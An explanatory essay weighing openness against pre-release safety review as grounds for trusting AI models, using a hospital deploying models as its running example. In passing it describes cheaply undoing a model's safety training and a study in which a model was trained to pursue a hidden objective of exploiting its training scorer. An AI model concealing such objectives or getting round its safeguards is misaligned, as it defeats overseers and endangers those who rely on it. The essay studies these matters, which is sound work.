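# Openness and safety review before release as grounds for trusting AI models

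## What openness, trust and prior review mean

When a company announces a powerful new AI model, it usually describes what the model can do, reports some test results and offers access on its own terms. A hospital that wants to use the model to summarise patient records or suggest diagnoses must decide whether to rely on it. The hospital did not build the model or see the company test it, and it will answer to its patients if a summary leaves out an allergy. Some people hold that the company should earn the hospital's trust through openness, by publishing the model, or at least the facts about it, so that anyone can check. Others hold that somebody must examine the model for safety before release, and that the company may delay, restrict or refuse access depending on the result.

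Hospitals in the United States face this decision often, and with limited resources. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, 93% of whom said their organisations had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers. Nearly all of those organisations evaluated the tools in some way, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated testing environment. The sample is small, and the leaders did not agree on what "validation" means. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to ask a supplier how it tested a tool for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, also cautions that such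 tools may not undergo consistent external review. Hospitals therefore depend heavily on evidence that others produce.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training stores what the model learns as numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and especially frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines frontier models as those within one year of the state of the art.

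Safeguards are measures to keep a model from causing harm. Some are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers apply others on their own servers, where they can filter requests and answers, monitor use, limit volume and cut off users. A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine can leave out the filters and monitoring. Trained refusals are not much harder to remove once the weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

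A safety evaluation measures how a model behaves in situations where it could cause harm. Testers may measure how much it would help a novice build a biological weapon, or how easily a user can get past its refusals. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. A hospital using a model needs evaluation to learn how often it errs, and verification to confirm whether the company ran the tests it reports.

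Developers also use their own models before public release, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. A company's staff may therefore have worked with a model for some time when a pre-release review begins. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches a customer.

### Three kinds of openness

"Openness" can refer to the artefact, to information about it, or to the decisions of the people who made it.

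Openness of the artefact means publishing the model or the materials that went into it. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) divide these into the weights, the training data and the pipeline (the code and documentation for processing the data and for training and testing the model). OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 come with none of the three. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights but the data and pipeline stay private. Fully open models, such as the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, come with their weights, training data and training code. Most models whose makers advertise transparency are open-weight only.

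A developer can also widen access by degrees without publishing a model's weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. A hosted model lets a user type a question and read an answer. An API lets outside programs send requests to the developer's servers, which allows more systematic study while the developer can still track what users do.

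Openness of information, or disclosure, means publishing facts about a model or its developer rather than the model itself. Developers do this mainly through system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, but also through safety policies and incident reports. A company can disclose a great deal about a closed model, or publish a model's weights with almost no documentation.

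Governments can require disclosure and later drop the requirement. US rules required developers of certified health software to supply a "model card" for predictive tools, which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened to a nutrition label. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes a final rule, published in late October 2026, in which the federal office for health information technology drops this requirement. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. From then on, a hospital that wants the information on the card may have to obtain it by contract.

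Openness about decisions means disclosing who chose to release a model, what evidence they had, who objected, and what result would have changed their minds. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal any of this, and a system card may leave it out. Commercial deadlines can push a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff. This kind of openness matters most to the hospital when the next version arrives, because the existing test results describe only the earlier model, while a record of how the company weighed them gives some indication of how it will handle the new one.

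### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a thing or organisation, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing or organisation itself, and either can exist without the other.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust and trustworthiness in terms of a contract, which is an expectation about what the model will do, for instance that its summaries will not omit a recorded allergy. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Trust requires risk, so a physician who already knows the answer and only checks whether the model agrees is not trusting the model.

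On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test for this by changing how well the model can keep the contract and seeing whether the trust changes too. Suppose the hospital's doctors trust a tool because its screens are clear and fast. If somebody swapped in a worse model behind the same screens, the doctors would trust it just as much, so their trust was unwarranted from the start, even if the original model was excellent. Jacovi and Miller cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues, who describe a case where the interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

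Trust is warranted if it rests on evidence that its object is trustworthy, and if that evidence would have been different had the object been untrustworthy. This standard is demanding for both sides of the dispute. A system card does not warrant trust if it would have read the same for a dangerous model, and neither does a certificate from a reviewer who never refuses one.

Few patients or hospitals will gather such evidence themselves. Jacovi and Miller allow for trust by proxy, in which experts judge the model's reasoning or behaviour and other people rely on their opinion. Whether an expert deserves that reliance is a question of trust between people, which facts about the model cannot settle. Prior review works by proxy, and openness mostly does too, since patients who never examine the published weights benefit only through the people who do.

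Trustworthiness also depends on context, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) includes in its definition by tying trustworthiness to explicit commitments. The hospital can check a commitment about summaries against its own records, but even a careful local trial gives it no practical way to check that the same model will refuse to help a stranger make a weapon. Its patients have a stake in that commitment too, as members of the public. Zingg and colleagues note that the victims of such misuse may never have used the model.

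### Prior review and its neighbours

Prior review is an examination of a model's safety completed before general release. The developer's own staff can do it. They know the model best, but their employer gains from a favourable result. An independent assessor, an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or practices, has less stake in the result but often lacks the access it needs. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

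Reviews differ in how binding they are as well as in who conducts them. Approval is a prior review that legally blocks release if the result is negative. Any weaker review is advice, which works only as far as the developer is willing to act on it. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management initiatives were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

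Approval can also rest on different criteria from the ones that matter to an adopter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market. But *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report from a *Journal of the American Medical Association* summit, which found that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof of better outcomes for patients, and that many health AI tools fall outside the agency's oversight altogether. Device regulation suits general-purpose models even less well, because it starts from an intended use and these models have many.

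Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, with a chance to stop between steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which a developer first offers access through an API, looks for dangerous features, and later publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Some of the evidence then comes from how people actually use the model, which a prior review has to predict. However, this means that some people already have access while the developer is still learning about the model.

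Withholding means announcing or describing a model while refusing general access to it for safety reasons. It can overlap with staged release, as it did in 2019 when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and released four sizes over nine months. A company may withhold a model after a thorough review or without any review, and outsiders cannot tell which unless the company also lets them examine its decision.

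| Arrangement | What it reveals | To whom | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights, or weights with data and code | The model itself and, if fully open, how the developer made it | Anyone with the skill and the computers | No; it is a release, and nobody can recall it |
| Disclosure | Facts that the developer selects or the law requires | The public | Not by itself |
| Withholding | A description, sometimes with test results | The public; chosen partners may get access | Yes, for as long as the developer chooses |
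| Staged release | Behaviour under growing use | Early users first, then wider groups | Yes, between steps, until the weights are public |
| Developer's own prior review | Internal test results | Staff; outsiders see what the company publishes | Only if the company heeds it |
| Independent or government review as advice | Test results and whatever confidential material the developer shares | The reviewer; the public may get a summary | Only if the company heeds it |
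| Approval | The evidence that the law demands | The approving authority; sometimes the public | Yes, by law |

The dispute is heated largely because of the point in the first row. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Zingg and colleagues observe that it can't take back weights it has published. The developer therefore has to judge the model's safety before publishing the weights, assuming that hostile users will tamper with the model.

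### Openness with and without review

Under these definitions, a model can be both open and reviewed before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly suggested releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes tampering tests and staged deployment among the safeguards for open-weight models. Reviewing an open-weight model is harder than reviewing a closed one because the review has to cover what the model could become after malicious retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating that worst case as an unsolved problem.

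A model can also have neither openness nor review. At the far end of Solaiman's gradient, only a few people inside the company know that the model exists. If they use it internally without a safety review, the public has no way of noticing that the review is missing. A company can also provide one without the other. It may show a closed model to assessors under a confidentiality agreement, or upload an open-weight model without review on the day training ends. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* attributes a preference for closed models to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a preference for open ones to NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, but neither preference shows whether a company is committed to review.

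The main disagreement is over whether openness can replace review. Defenders of openness often argue by analogy with open-source software, where the hope is that enough independent readers will find every bug. Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone cannot support well-calibrated trust in frontier models, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

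The claim under test is that openness alone gives the public enough warranted trust to make prior review unnecessary. For this to be true, the published material must be able to reveal a dangerous model, and competent people must examine it. Their findings must then reach the public and raise or lower its trust accordingly. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a critic of transparency as a cure for mistrust, would not take this for granted. Since nobody can recall published weights, all of this must happen before the harm that prior review would have prevented.

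## What published weights, data and code let outsiders check

The analogy with open-source software rests on the many-eyes argument: anyone may read the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, so somebody will notice each bug and users need not trust the author. To carry over to AI models, it needs four premises:

1. Outsiders can find dangerous faults by inspecting what a developer publishes.
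2. Enough competent people will actually inspect it.
3. Once somebody finds a fault, the developer or the users can repair it.
4. Developers behave more honestly because they know that others can look.

In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues examined the comparison with software and found that it mostly fails for language models. Their study reviews other people's experiments, and they expect some of its conclusions to change as tools improve. They work at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions that developed the fully open model Apertus.

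### Software, open models and closed models compared

A reader of source code can usually work out what the program will do, because programmers write code to be understood. With little effort, she can also confirm that the program on her computer came from that code, by rebuilding it in a controlled way and comparing the two files bit by bit.

Neither step works for a language model. People didn't write its weights and can't tell from those billions of numbers how it will answer a given question. The training data is easier to read, but there is far too much to read in full, and automated tools can't yet search it thoroughly enough to find every danger. The table summarizes Zingg and colleagues' comparison.

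| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user takes on trust | That the company serves the model it advertises, trained it safely, built in nothing malicious and will not change its behaviour later | That the published weights came from the published data and code, and that the data conceal nothing malicious; also, in part, the makers of any closed models used along the way | In principle little, if many people review the code; in practice, that the code is complete and the tools for building and signing it are sound |
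| What a user can check | Answers to prompts, including benchmark results | All of that, plus the integrity of the files, the code, the data, the internals of the weights and short stretches of training | The integrity of the files, the code, and whether the program matches the code |
| What a dishonest developer has to get past | Users' complaints and any compulsory tests or audits | All of that, plus inspection of the weights, data and code | Code reviewers, tests and comparison with a rebuilt program |

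A fully open model gives outsiders more to work with than a closed one. The company behind a closed model can deceive users by serving a different model from the one it advertised, or by changing it later without notice. A hospital that downloads an open model's weights avoids this because it runs the same file it tested, and its local trial stays valid for as long as it keeps that file. Open-weight models offer the same protection, even without published data or code.

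Researchers have shown that a model can contain planted behaviours that inspecting its data and weights may not reveal. Publishing the data and code would help more if outsiders could at least confirm that the weights came from that data and code.

### Why nobody can cheaply repeat the training

The direct way to confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights would be to train the model again and compare the results, but the first obstacle is cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to train and evaluate a model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights). At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run for the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took around 6 million GPU-hours. Both projects are small compared with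 frontier models, but hardly any hospital or university could afford to repeat either.

Even an outsider who could afford to repeat the training would not get the same weights from the same recipe. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if the low-level scheduling changes. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so the small differences carry forward.

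*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat some of Ai2's published training runs. The researchers rebuilt the settings from Ai2's scripts because the published models came without them. For each released run they checked, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, one random seed reproduced the initial weights exactly, and the order of the data also matched. By the end of training, however, their 150-million-parameter rerun differed from the original by more than the limit at which they had committed in advance to stop and investigate. They went on to the larger model anyway, partly because two of their own runs differed from each other by a similar amount.

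That decision was sensible for their purposes, but it would not satisfy an auditor. An outsider who retrains the model and gets slightly different weights cannot tell whether rounding caused the difference or the developer left something out of the published recipe.

### Methods for proving how a model was trained

Computer scientists have proposed several ways round this. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier repeats selected stretches of training between checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved weights. The margin allowed for rounding could also hide some cheating, and Zingg and colleagues cite later work that found the method too fragile to rely on. A developer could instead prove mathematically that it trained the model as described, without revealing the data,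 but such proofs still require too much computation for training a large model from the start. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists recent examples for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data.

Verifiable training removes the rounding differences. In the most complete demonstration, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any step and get exactly the same numbers. Their software fixes the order of every sum on every type of chip and the order in which the model sees the data. At every training step, it also computed a hash of the model's state, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes. To check a step, an auditor can use one ordinary machine to do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and compare the result with the published record. No single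 auditor could cover all 80,957 steps, so the company proposes that many people each check a few.

Donaghy and colleagues report that training this way takes about five times as long as training with ordinary optimised software, but that comparison leaves out the time spent computing hashes. With hashing at every step, as in the actual run, their measurements imply that it takes nearly seven times as long. They trained on about a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a comparable OLMo model, and their model does worse on standard tests. A complete audit would also require volunteers to repeat roughly the whole run between them, which would take about 32,000 GPU-hours. The main run of the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took nearly 190 times as many. The arithmetic library is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn for part of the check unless they can read the library's source code.

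Other arrangements may need less computation. In *Verde* (2025), two parties run the same training program, and if they disagree, a procedure narrows the dispute to one step and then to one operation within it. A referee then has to settle only that operation, though somebody independent still has to repeat the training. The reproducible arithmetic added around 60% overhead for a model with about a billion parameters on a single GPU, a much easier setting than Gensyn's cluster.

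Attested training relies on hardware instead of repeating the training. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. The hardware measures the code the developer loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The training code then adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced to the report. If the developer changes the code or the data, the signed report no longer matches the published files. The user has to trust the chip manufacturer and trust that nobody can break into the sealed environment. So far researchers have shown this to work only for small models and for fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues think that newer GPUs with such environments may soon lift this limit. They also observe that the public can use the report only if the weights, data and code are all available, which would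 make full openness considerably more valuable than it is now.

Even perfect proof of this kind would show only that the developer trained the model as declared. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it would not remove the model's biases, and somebody would still have to find out whether the declared data had made the model dangerous.

### A worked example: Apertus 1.5

Suppose the hospital is considering Apertus 1.5 for summarising patient records. This is about as favourable a case for openness as exists today. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They publish the weights, the sources of all the training data, the training and testing code, and checkpoints from various stages of training.

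The hospital's engineers can compare the hash of the downloaded file with the one the makers publish. A match shows that nobody altered the copy on the way. They can then rerun the makers' tests on that file instead of taking the reported results on trust. On one test of short factual questions, the smaller model gave false answers to about 72% and the larger to about 60%.

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a closed model's good test score reflects ability or the presence of the test questions in its training data. With these open models, the engineers can search the training data for the questions and use the checkpoints to find out when a fault appeared. On a set of requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% after one stage of training and 81.5% after the later stages that shaped its values and manners. Some of those requests deserve refusal,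 but a hospital whose doctors ask about overdoses could test the checkpoint from each stage on the doctors' questions to see when the model began refusing them.

The engineers could also repeat part of the training by continuing from one checkpoint and seeing whether they arrive near the next. The result would be only approximate, partly because of rounding and partly because training depends on running averages that the software carries from step to step. These averages make up about 90% of a full checkpoint, and the makers saved space by keeping them only at the boundaries between phases.

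The hospital has to trust the makers for the rest, above all their claim that they trained these weights on the data they list. An honest team can get this wrong. Xu and colleagues report that they discarded the first training run of the smaller model partly because it had silently omitted the better English web text, the mathematics and the computer code. The files were scattered across personal directories, with no single list of them. The team noticed because test results stayed poor. If they had missed the error and published those weights with the intended recipe, outsiders would have had no direct way to discover the mismatch.

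Some of the image data also come as lists of web addresses. Whoever controls a website can change or remove its images, so a later user may not be able to assemble the same collection that the makers downloaded when they built the dataset.

Access to all the training data does not guarantee an explanation of a model's behaviour either. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company created it, particularly in languages with little training material, although the previous version did not. Its developers searched the data from the later training stages and found nothing that conveyed another provider's identity. They suspect that the model learned this from text written by other AI models, but they could not trace the source. If the people who assembled the data cannot explain a conspicuous and fairly harmless fault, outsiders are unlikely to predict a rare and dangerous one by reading the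 same data.

### Who looks, and what they find

Zingg and colleagues deliberately consider what users could do rather than what they are likely to do, so their findings describe the best case for openness. Experience with software suggests that openness usually helps less. They cite empirical research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, and they point to flaws in open code that went unnoticed for years. The argument that many eyes catch flaws does hold for the parts of a model release that are ordinary code. For example, some models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have come with malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can spot by reading them.

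A month before Apertus 1.5 was released, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the weights and found problems that internal testing had missed. The company OnPrem.ai traced one of these to a faulty setting in the larger model. When the model asked an outside program for information, it could carry on writing and invent the program's reply, which in a hospital might mean an invented laboratory result. The engineers were mainly checking whether the model was ready to deploy, and they did so by invitation before the public had access. The episode is good evidence for letting outsiders examine a model, but it is also an example of review before release.

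*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how much access helps. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automatic scoring system used in training, even where its scoring was mistaken. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and used tools for interpreting its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective.

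This result is the strongest support for the first premise because it suggests that skilled people with full access can find something that prompting alone would miss. But it involved only four teams and one model, and because the successful teams had both weights and data, the comparison does not show which mattered more. The teams also knew that they were looking for something. A developer with something to hide could leave the most revealing material out of the data it publishes, and outsiders would struggle to prove the omission. The model also did not need to be public, because Anthropic gave the teams what they needed privately, as a company could do for any assessor it was willing to admit.

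### Repairing a model that people have already downloaded

Programmers can often fix a flaw in a program by changing a few lines and sending out an automatic update. Developers of language models have no equivalent. They can try to train the fault away or make the model unlearn it, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only leave the fault better hidden. The surest remedy is to train again from scratch, but there is no established way to deliver the new version. Many users run their copies offline, and some have altered them so much that an update would not work.

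Software users also have a selfish reason to install security updates, because the flaw usually threatens them. The hospital would want a repaired model for the same reason. But someone who downloaded a model for help with a weapon will keep the unrepaired version. The developer of an open model can only release a better version and hope that people switch, whereas a new filter on a closed model can protect everyone at once.

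Good-faith researchers who publish a way round a model's safeguards can make matters worse for a time, because they also inform everyone who still has the vulnerable copy. Some of these attacks also work on other models, including closed ones. Xu and colleagues rely less on the refusals they trained into Apertus than on the models being too limited to help malicious users much. That is a reasonable defence for Apertus today, but it weakens as the models become more capable.

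The third premise thus fails in the cases that matter most to the public. People who review software can take their time, because users can install a repair whenever it comes, but outsiders who examine published weights do not have that time.

### Whether exposure keeps developers honest

A defender of openness could still argue that publication improves behaviour, because few developers would want to risk getting caught, even if the chance is small. Zingg and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how large the chance is. A programmer who distributes a program that differs from its published source code can expect to be caught, since anyone can rebuild the program from that code, but a model developer who omits part of the training data runs much less risk. And if outsiders find something malicious in the data, they may not be able to prove who put it there, because developers collect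 much of their data from websites that other people control.

Exposure seems to affect developers' behavior where problems are easy to detect. Anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted books or personal details, and rights holders can use what they find in court. Some developers have become more careful about what they train on. Others have responded by publishing less, and Zingg and colleagues describe a decline in open training data because of legal uncertainty. Many makers who advertise transparency publish only the weights, so a developer can evidently gain some of the goodwill that openness brings while withholding the material outsiders would need to check the model.

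The Apertus report is unusually frank about the discarded run and the unexplained identity claims. Openness may have encouraged that honesty, but it may equally be that candid people are more likely to publish everything.

### What openness does provide

Independent research is probably the clearest benefit. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what is known about the weaknesses of language models comes from research on open-weight models, and this research has helped protect closed models too. The Apertus project runs a public platform for studies of its models' internals. In one study, a tool for detecting false statements worked on one of Meta's Llama models but at first failed on Apertus. Researchers found that signals inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its deeper layers, a diagnosis outsiders could not have made by prompting a closed model. The makers revisited part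 of their training method as a result.

Openness also lets other people build on the work. Xu and colleagues publish the recipes they ran so that institutions that cannot afford to train from scratch can continue from the existing models. They claim that readers can trace everything in their report to published material. This is fair as a statement about documentation, but it does not amount to proof, for the reasons given above. Still, a scientist testing a training method can learn a great deal from a rerun that gives slightly different results.

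A hospital that relies on a single supplier risks losing access to its model. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls that suspended access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. Xu and colleagues argue that public administrations and regulated sectors need models whose behaviour is "fixed and documented" and which they can run without depending on a vendor. Nobody can withdraw weights that a hospital has already downloaded. At least five outside companies also offer Apertus 1.5 as a service, so a customer unhappy with one can move to another. The hospital will still need suitable hardware to run the model itself, and it will depend on the makers for better versions.

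Finally, publication can reduce the power of the few companies that build the most capable models. Donaghy and colleagues complain that these companies decide who may use the models, and that this harms research. They want a development process that lets outsiders verify claims about models rather than take them "on trust". Publication does help newcomers and gives public institutions an alternative. But training costs millions of dollars, so few organisations will be able to produce a competitive model, however much the others publish.

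The Apertus developers offered all of these benefits after a safety review. They tested every release candidate by hand, gave outside evaluators versions with the refusals removed, and reserved the right to block the release over a single serious risk.

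## What published safety reports can and cannot establish

Companies that keep their weights private also publish safety reports, but readers cannot rerun the tests on a downloaded copy of the model, as the hospital could with Apertus. Most of what the hospital knows about a closed model's safety testing will be what the company chose to write down.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that developers publish the card when they deploy the model and update it after any substantial revision. They could leave out details that would endanger the public or the model's security.

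A safety framework is a standing policy that covers all of a company's models. Companies use various names for it, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good one would contain. In it, the company states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if novices using the model can complete more than a certain share of the steps towards a biological weapon, the company's filters must catch a certain share of dangerous requests. If the filters fall short, the company pauses development or release until they improve.

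A framework and a card could together give a reader real evidence, because the company sets a standard for release in the framework before anyone knows the results, then reports in the card whether the model met it. To release a model that failed the standard, the company would have to publish the contradiction, misreport the result or rewrite the framework, and outsiders could at least notice the rewriting. This depends on the framework stating the standard precisely enough to check, and on the card reporting the results fully and truthfully.

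### Which statements a reader can check

Suppose the hospital can use a closed model through an API and has the model's system card. The table lists five typical statements, with invented figures.

| Statement in the card | What the hospital can do | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 85% on a public benchmark | Run the same benchmark | That the model did not see the questions in training |
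| The model refuses 98% of harmful requests | Try some requests of its own | That the developer's requests were hard enough and that it counted every failure |
| Without its safeguards, the model gives novices little help with a biological weapon | Nothing, because it cannot get that version | The whole statement |
| An outside body tested the model before release | Ask the body to confirm it | How much access the body had, unless it publishes its own account |
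| Staff monitored the model closely during internal testing | Nothing | The whole statement |

The hospital can check the statements relevant to ordinary use fairly well. The public has more at stake in the third and fifth statements, which nobody outside the developer can check without its help. The developer has good reason to withhold some of the evidence, but readers still lack it. A version without safeguards is dangerous to hand out, and a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon.

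Some statements are also too vague to check, even with access to the model. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as an example of poor reporting. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and test it, but Meta's statement includes no result to compare with their own and doesn't specify how large an uplift would count as meaningful.

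### Tests with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, writing for the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how developers reported their safety tests. Tests run before a developer adds safeguards measure what the model could do in the worst case, while tests run afterwards measure whether the safeguards work. Most of the companies they looked at reported only one kind. OpenAI reported both for its model o1. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not clearly define that term or test the finished safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

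To show why both are necessary, they tested four models themselves. They measured each model's knowledge with questions on potentially dangerous chemistry, chosen to be harmless enough that the models would answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers on dangerous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
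|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A report with only the knowledge scores would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, although GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests. A report with only the compliance rates would have made o1 look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored far higher on knowledge and would be more useful to anyone who got past its refusals.

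The figures are illustrative and describe models that their makers have since replaced. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute for a proper test of what those versions could do. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It applies most strongly to open-weight models, whose trained refusals are easy to remove, yet the makers of these models reported the least.

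### When a company reports only its best result

Even a true statement can mislead if the reader doesn't know how the developer selected it. Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any test results, that a model has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe models pass the developer's test 95% of the time, unsafe models pass it 30% of the time, and the developer reports that this model passed.

If 800 of 1,000 such models are safe and the developer runs the test once on each, 760 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones pass. An honest report of one pass therefore raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.80 to about 0.93 (760 out of 820).

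Suppose the developer runs the test four times on each model and reports a pass if any run succeeds. Practically all 800 safe models pass at least once. An unsafe model fails all four runs 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so about 152 of the 200 unsafe models also get a reported pass. The probability that a model with a reported pass is safe is now 800 out of 952, or about 0.84. With ten runs, it would round to 0.80, the same as before any testing, so a reported pass would be almost no evidence of safety.

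| What the developer did and reported | Chance of this report from a safe model | Chance from an unsafe model | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which passed | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Four runs, reporting only a pass | Almost 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Four runs, reporting all four as passes | 0.81 | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| Four runs, reporting one pass and three failures | 0.0005 | 0.41 | 0.005 |

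The model in the last row passed once and failed three times, so it is almost certainly unsafe. But if its card mentions only the pass, a trusting reader would put the model's chance of being safe at 93%.

This also hurts developers that run the test once and report the result faithfully. They get no credit for doing so, because their cards look exactly like those of developers that report the best of four runs. If the reader thinks the two practices equally likely, a reported pass raises the probability only to about 0.88.

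The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If an unsafe model passes because of a blind spot in the test, it will probably pass every time. The developer then gains little by choosing among runs, but four honestly reported passes are also hardly stronger evidence than one. A developer can also select results in subtler ways, by changing the prompts, allowing the model fewer attempts or testing several versions. It may do this without meaning to deceive, for instance by rerunning tests after disappointing results, because something seemed to have gone wrong, but never after good ones.

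A developer can reduce the problem by announcing in advance which tests it will run and how many times, and then publishing every result. Readers would still have to trust that it did no other runs, unless someone with access to its records confirmed this.

### How much companies disclose and promise

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies reveal about their models, using 100 indicators on matters such as the data, labour and computing that went into a model. For the first edition, in 2023, the index team collected public information on 10 companies, scored it and let the companies contest their scores before publication. For the second edition, in 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed facts they had never published. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100.

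In 2025 the average score fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened once people began using their models. Part of the fall may come from a harder test and new entrants, since the team had added indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the industry as a whole evidently did not sustain its earlier gain.

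The index gives credit for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact is. IBM's score means that a hospital can find answers to most of the index's questions about IBM's model, but not that those answers are true or reassuring.

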